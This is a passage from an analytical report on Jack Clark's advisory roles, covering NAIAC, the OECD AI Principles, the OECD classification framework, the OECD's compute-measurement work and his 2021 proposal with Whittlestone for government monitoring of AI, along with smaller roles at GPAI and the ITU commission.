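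So industry members didn't stop NAIAC from giving advice that their employers might dislike. But most of what the committee asked of companies was voluntary, and a committee with fewer executives might have asked for more. Still, excluding industry members would have left the committee with less expertise, because in 2022 few people outside the large AI companies had tested the most advanced models. It would have been reasonable to keep people like Clark as members and publish which discussions and votes they took part in.

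### Whether NAIAC still operates

It is unclear whether NAIAC is still active in late 2026. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's papers as of 21 January 2025, lists nothing later than October 2024. The remaining original members' terms were due to end in April 2025. The Commerce Department had added four members in September 2024, with terms until September 2027, but the law requires at least nine. Unless the department reappointed some of the original members or appointed new ones, NAIAC has been below that minimum since spring 2025.

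## The OECD expert groups and other international bodies

By the time Clark joined NAIAC in 2022, he had worked with the OECD on principles for AI, a method for classifying AI systems and a study of national computing power. The OECD can't force its members to follow its AI standards. Its expert groups have influence mainly when governments use the definitions, checklists and data the groups produce.

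### The expert group behind the AI Principles

According to the OECD's list of participants, the group that did the groundwork for the OECD AI Principles in 2018 and 2019 had 55 members. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired it. The invited experts included Clark and people from DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and UNESCO. Clark moderated neither the subgroup on what counts as AI nor the one on the stages of a system's life, from design to use.

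Five of the ten principles are for anyone who builds or runs AI, and cover benefit to people and the planet, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five are for governments, and cover research funding, access to data and computing, regulation, jobs and skills, and international cooperation. The OECD describes the principles as the first AI standards that governments pledged to build into their policies. The participant list doesn't show who proposed what, and one outside expert among 55 members is unlikely to have alone shaped much of the text.

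### The classification framework

The OECD's next working group wanted to give officials a common checklist for describing an AI system before they decide what to do about it, since a virtual assistant, a self-driving car and an algorithm that recommends videos to children carry very different risks. Clark's contribution to this group is better documented. The OECD credits him and his two co-chairs with helping to research and draft key sections of the February 2022 report, together with OECD staff and four other experts, though it doesn't say who wrote which parts.

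A draft from February 2021 had four dimensions. The final framework has five:

- **People & Planet:** who uses the system, whom it affects, whether they can opt out or challenge a result, and what it could do to their rights, well-being and jobs.
- **Economic Context:** the industry and purpose, how widely organisations use the system, how mature it is, and whether essential services depend on it.
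- **Data & Input:** where the data come from, who owns them, whether they identify anyone, and whether they suit the task.
- **AI Model:** whether the system follows human-written rules, learns from data or does both, whether it keeps changing in use, and whether users can understand its results.
- **Task & Output:** what the system does, such as forecasting or recognising images, how much it does without a human, and how anyone can evaluate it.

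The OECD links the answers to its principles. If a system's users have no training, for example, that matters for accountability and safety.

### Classifying a credit-scoring system

One of the OECD's worked examples is a system that helps a bank decide whether to lend someone money.

The first step is to identify the people involved. The user is a bank employee, whom the OECD classes as an amateur. The system affects the bank and its customers, and customers can't opt out. A score could affect their right to equal treatment, their property and their economic rights. An official could conclude from this step alone that customers need an explanation of their score and a way to appeal.

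In its economic context, the system belongs to the financial sector, operates for profit, is widely used and is fully mature. Its failure would disrupt an essential service.

The system uses rules from experts, personal details from applicants, observed payments, and other credit ratings. Some of the data are fixed, some change occasionally, like salary, and some arrive in real time. The OECD lists gender among the fixed data, which is a reason to check for discrimination. The data identify the applicant, and their quality is unknown.

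The model combines human-written rules with patterns learned from data, and it keeps changing while in use, so a bank that tested it for bias at launch would need to test it again later. Whether users can get an explanation depends on the system.

Finally, the task is mainly forecasting. The OECD rates the system's autonomy as low and says that methods for evaluating it exist.

The result describes the system without giving it an overall grade. The OECD left risk levels to later work but listed three typical criteria: how serious the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and whether they can opt out. A widely used credit-scoring system that nobody can refuse would probably count as fairly risky.

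Some answers are doubtful even in this simple example. The report classifies credit scoring as "human language technologies", which looks like a mistake, since the system works on rules and financial records. The OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), slides from the framework's launch, rates the autonomy of credit scoring as medium. Two agencies using the framework separately could easily also disagree.

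### Testing the framework and using it

More than 60 experts took part in the working group, and the OECD received over 850 comments and survey responses in a public consultation in May and June 2021. About 700 of the surveys were incomplete, so the test was less thorough than it sounds. Only 151 people fully classified one of the seven sample systems, and one of those systems got seven complete responses. Another 18 people classified a system of their own choice.

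Survey respondents gave fairly consistent answers about people and economic context but struggled with the technical questions, often because the information wasn't public. On average, only 56% agreed on how autonomous a system was, and 52% on whether its data were good enough. In response, the OECD marked the least reliable criteria for use only where objective information is available.

The framework also works better for specific applications than for general-purpose models. To classify GPT-3, the OECD had to choose a use, and it chose creative writing. GPT-3 was therefore classified as having low autonomy and no critical function, but a medical adviser built on the same model would be classified very differently. Classifying by use makes sense for a regulator dealing with hospitals or banks. It is less useful for the dangers that Clark later described to Congress, such as a model helping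 someone to make a biological weapon, because the model has that ability whatever product a company builds with it.

The clearest government use of the framework is in British healthcare. According to the OECD, the medicines regulator (MHRA) and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, were adapting it to sort AI products for assessment. Researchers had compared 21 candidate frameworks and ranked the OECD's as the most complete, according to the launch slides. The framework suits healthcare because assessors there deal with one product and one use at a time.

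In 2022 the OECD also planned to reuse the criteria in a common format for reporting AI incidents and in a method for assessing risk.

### Measuring a country's compute

Clark also co-chaired the OECD's expert group on compute. Keith Strier of Nvidia, who first led the group, set out its plan in a concept note, *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*. The group would find a way to measure a country's AI compute, build a tool for comparing countries, and develop a model to judge whether a country had enough compute for its goals. Strier considered adding up the performance of a country's machines, counting them by size class, or combining several indicators into one score. He decided to start with data centres and leave out phones, cars and other devices, although he cited a prediction that 80% of AI compute would move to such devices within a few years.

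The group's main report, the compute blueprint, came out in February 2023. According to the OECD's publication page, its abstract said that no country had data on its AI compute. The OECD's June 2023 version says that no country has *sufficient* data, which is easier to defend.

The blueprint shows how much the choice of measure matters. It uses the November 2022 edition of the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers:

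| Country | Share of the 500 machines | Share of their total performance |
|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | 11% |
| United States | 25% | 44% |
| Japan | 6% | 13% |

China comes first by number of machines and third by performance. Neither column measures AI compute directly, because the ranking includes machines used for all kinds of science and owners choose whether to submit them. Adding up performance is also misleading, since ten small machines can't necessarily do the work of one large one.

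There are several other difficulties:

- **Shared machines:** The same data centre can train an AI model or forecast the weather. One large cloud company estimated that its business customers spent only 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI.
- **Borders:** A French company may rent an American firm's chips in Ireland, and there is no agreed rule for which country should count them.
- **Secrecy:** A handful of companies dominate the market, and some treat figures on supply and customers as commercially sensitive.
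- **Different uses:** Training a model takes a great deal of compute at once. Running it takes little each time but often more in total, and most of the available data cover only training.

The group also ran a survey, which received 118 complete responses. Only 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute, and another 22% used some metrics irregularly. About half had trouble getting enough compute, and cost was the most common obstacle. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures can't be taken to represent whole countries.

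The blueprint recommends that governments plan for capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Capacity is how much compute a country has and needs, effectiveness is whether people have the skills, money and permission to use it, and resilience covers security, supply chains and environmental impact. The OECD also wanted common standards for collecting data, separate figures for AI and general computing, and better information on what AI systems need.

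The report distinguishes between scaling up, which means buying a few large systems to train advanced models, and scaling out, which means giving many people access to smaller ones. For students and junior researchers, a good laptop may be enough. This advice is sensible and less favourable to large purchases than one might expect from a group led partly by Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Anthropic, which uses a lot of them. But the report assumes that countries need sufficient compute to get AI's full economic benefit, and it gives much less attention to whether some countries would do better to spend the money on something else.

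The blueprint also links Clark to the NAIRR more directly than the Task Force's own report does. The OECD thanks Lynne Parker and Manish Parashar, who both co-chaired the Task Force, among the people associated with the compute group who contributed to or reviewed the paper. Clark therefore had a way to reach the Task Force's leaders while it was working. It isn't clear whether they discussed the NAIRR with him, and ideas could just as easily have passed from them to the OECD.

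### What became of the compute work

The OECD has since turned part of the blueprint into a working method, with help from researchers at Oxford University Innovation. The OECD paper *The geography of AI compute* describes how to count "cloud regions", the places where large cloud companies house their computers, and record which types of AI chip each region offers. The method covers nine companies that account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud services.

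A smaller pilot in 2023 covered six companies and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Of the OECD's 38 members, 13 had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced AI, four had enough only for running it, and 21 had none.

This method is real progress, because anyone can check the data and the OECD can repeat the count cheaply. But it records only whether a type of chip is available, so a region with a hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out companies' private clusters and government supercomputers, including one in Finland that was among the world's ten fastest in 2022. The first question in the original plan, how much compute a country has, still has no good answer.

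The compute group's current page, the OECD's *AI Compute*, publishes indicators that sort economies by the public cloud compute available in them. The OECD plans to automate data collection, add more chips and providers, and use the data in an OECD.AI Index.

Evidence that a government has based a decision on this work is harder to find. The blueprint lists many national computing projects, but most were under way before it came out. One clear case of outside use comes from a think tank, the Tony Blair Institute, whose *State of Compute Access* (2023) based its definition of compute partly on the OECD's.

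### Clark's argument for government monitoring

In August 2021, Clark and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge explained why they wanted governments to do this kind of work in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). They argued that technologies like facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard even though researchers had been working on them for over a decade. Governments track inflation and traffic continuously, they wrote, but for AI they mostly convened experts when a problem came up, which was too slow.

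Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments repeatedly measure AI systems over time. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. NIST tested more than a hundred systems the next year and also found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such testing to be continuous because companies keep updating their products.

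Officials could also monitor research. ImageNet is a standard set of pictures for testing image recognition, and researchers have made harder versions that use confusing photographs or cartoons and sculptures. If scores rose on the original but not on the harder versions, officials would know that systems were becoming more capable without becoming equally reliable. Officials could also track who was using large amounts of compute, since this would suggest which companies were about to build powerful models. The OECD's count of cloud regions doesn't show who is using the chips.

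Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the goals and keep the main data and tools themselves, while paying universities and companies for some of the work. Otherwise, they warned, industry would design the tests and "mark their own work". This was a fairly strong position for someone at an AI company. But they also hoped that better information would let governments act earlier and with a lighter touch than regulation, which would suit an AI company well.

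They raised the objection themselves that a government could set up a measurement office whose results no official uses. They suggested starting with small projects for departments that had already asked for help. That would make the results more useful, but it would also steer the office towards problems officials already know about, while the proposal was partly meant to warn them about new ones.

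Tests can also miss what matters. Whittlestone and Clark accepted that measurements alone can't capture AI's effects on society. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, adds that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities and that work on identifying threats is still early. A government that doesn't know which abilities are dangerous will struggle to choose the right tests.

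In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark said governments should generally see only what an ordinary customer could see, although companies might share some confidential information about security threats. The most serious objection is that a company can train a dangerous model long before any customer sees it. *The Closing Window* therefore calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and for legal protection for whistleblowers. This seems right for the most advanced models. The 2021 proposal is still reasonable for products already on sale, such as facial recognition, because a government can learn most of what it needs to know by buying and testing them.

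Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored them, the result would be harmful products, hurried laws and measurement schemes that served commercial interests. They expected only "some version" of this over "the coming years", so the prediction would be hard to disprove.

### GPAI, the Security Council and the AI for Good commission

There is less to assess from Clark's other international roles. According to the OECD, experts from GPAI's responsible AI group worked with the OECD's compute group on a 2022 report about the environmental impact of AI computing. Clark belonged to both groups that year, so he may have helped connect them.

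Clark briefed the UN Security Council once, in July 2023, and has a continuing seat on the AI for Good Global Commission. According to the ITU, the commission is tasked with finding practical ways to strengthen trust in AI, support responsible innovation and spread the benefits. Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* reports that the commission's founding document prioritizes the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

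The Eastleigh Voice's *President Paul Kagame named co-chair of new global commission on AI* also gives the number of founding members as 44, compared with Munga's 40. They include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, ministers from Singapore and Nigeria, and the chief executives of Accenture, Qualcomm, Vodafone and the AI company Cohere. Clark has a much smaller role in this group than he had in the OECD groups he co-chaired.

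At their first meeting in July 2026, the commissioners called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, according to the ITU. Few governments would disagree with this call, which commits nobody to anything. The commission may become more specific, since the ITU modelled it on an earlier broadband commission that helped shape international targets for internet access. But the commissioners meet only once a year, so progress will depend heavily on what they and the ITU's staff do between meetings.
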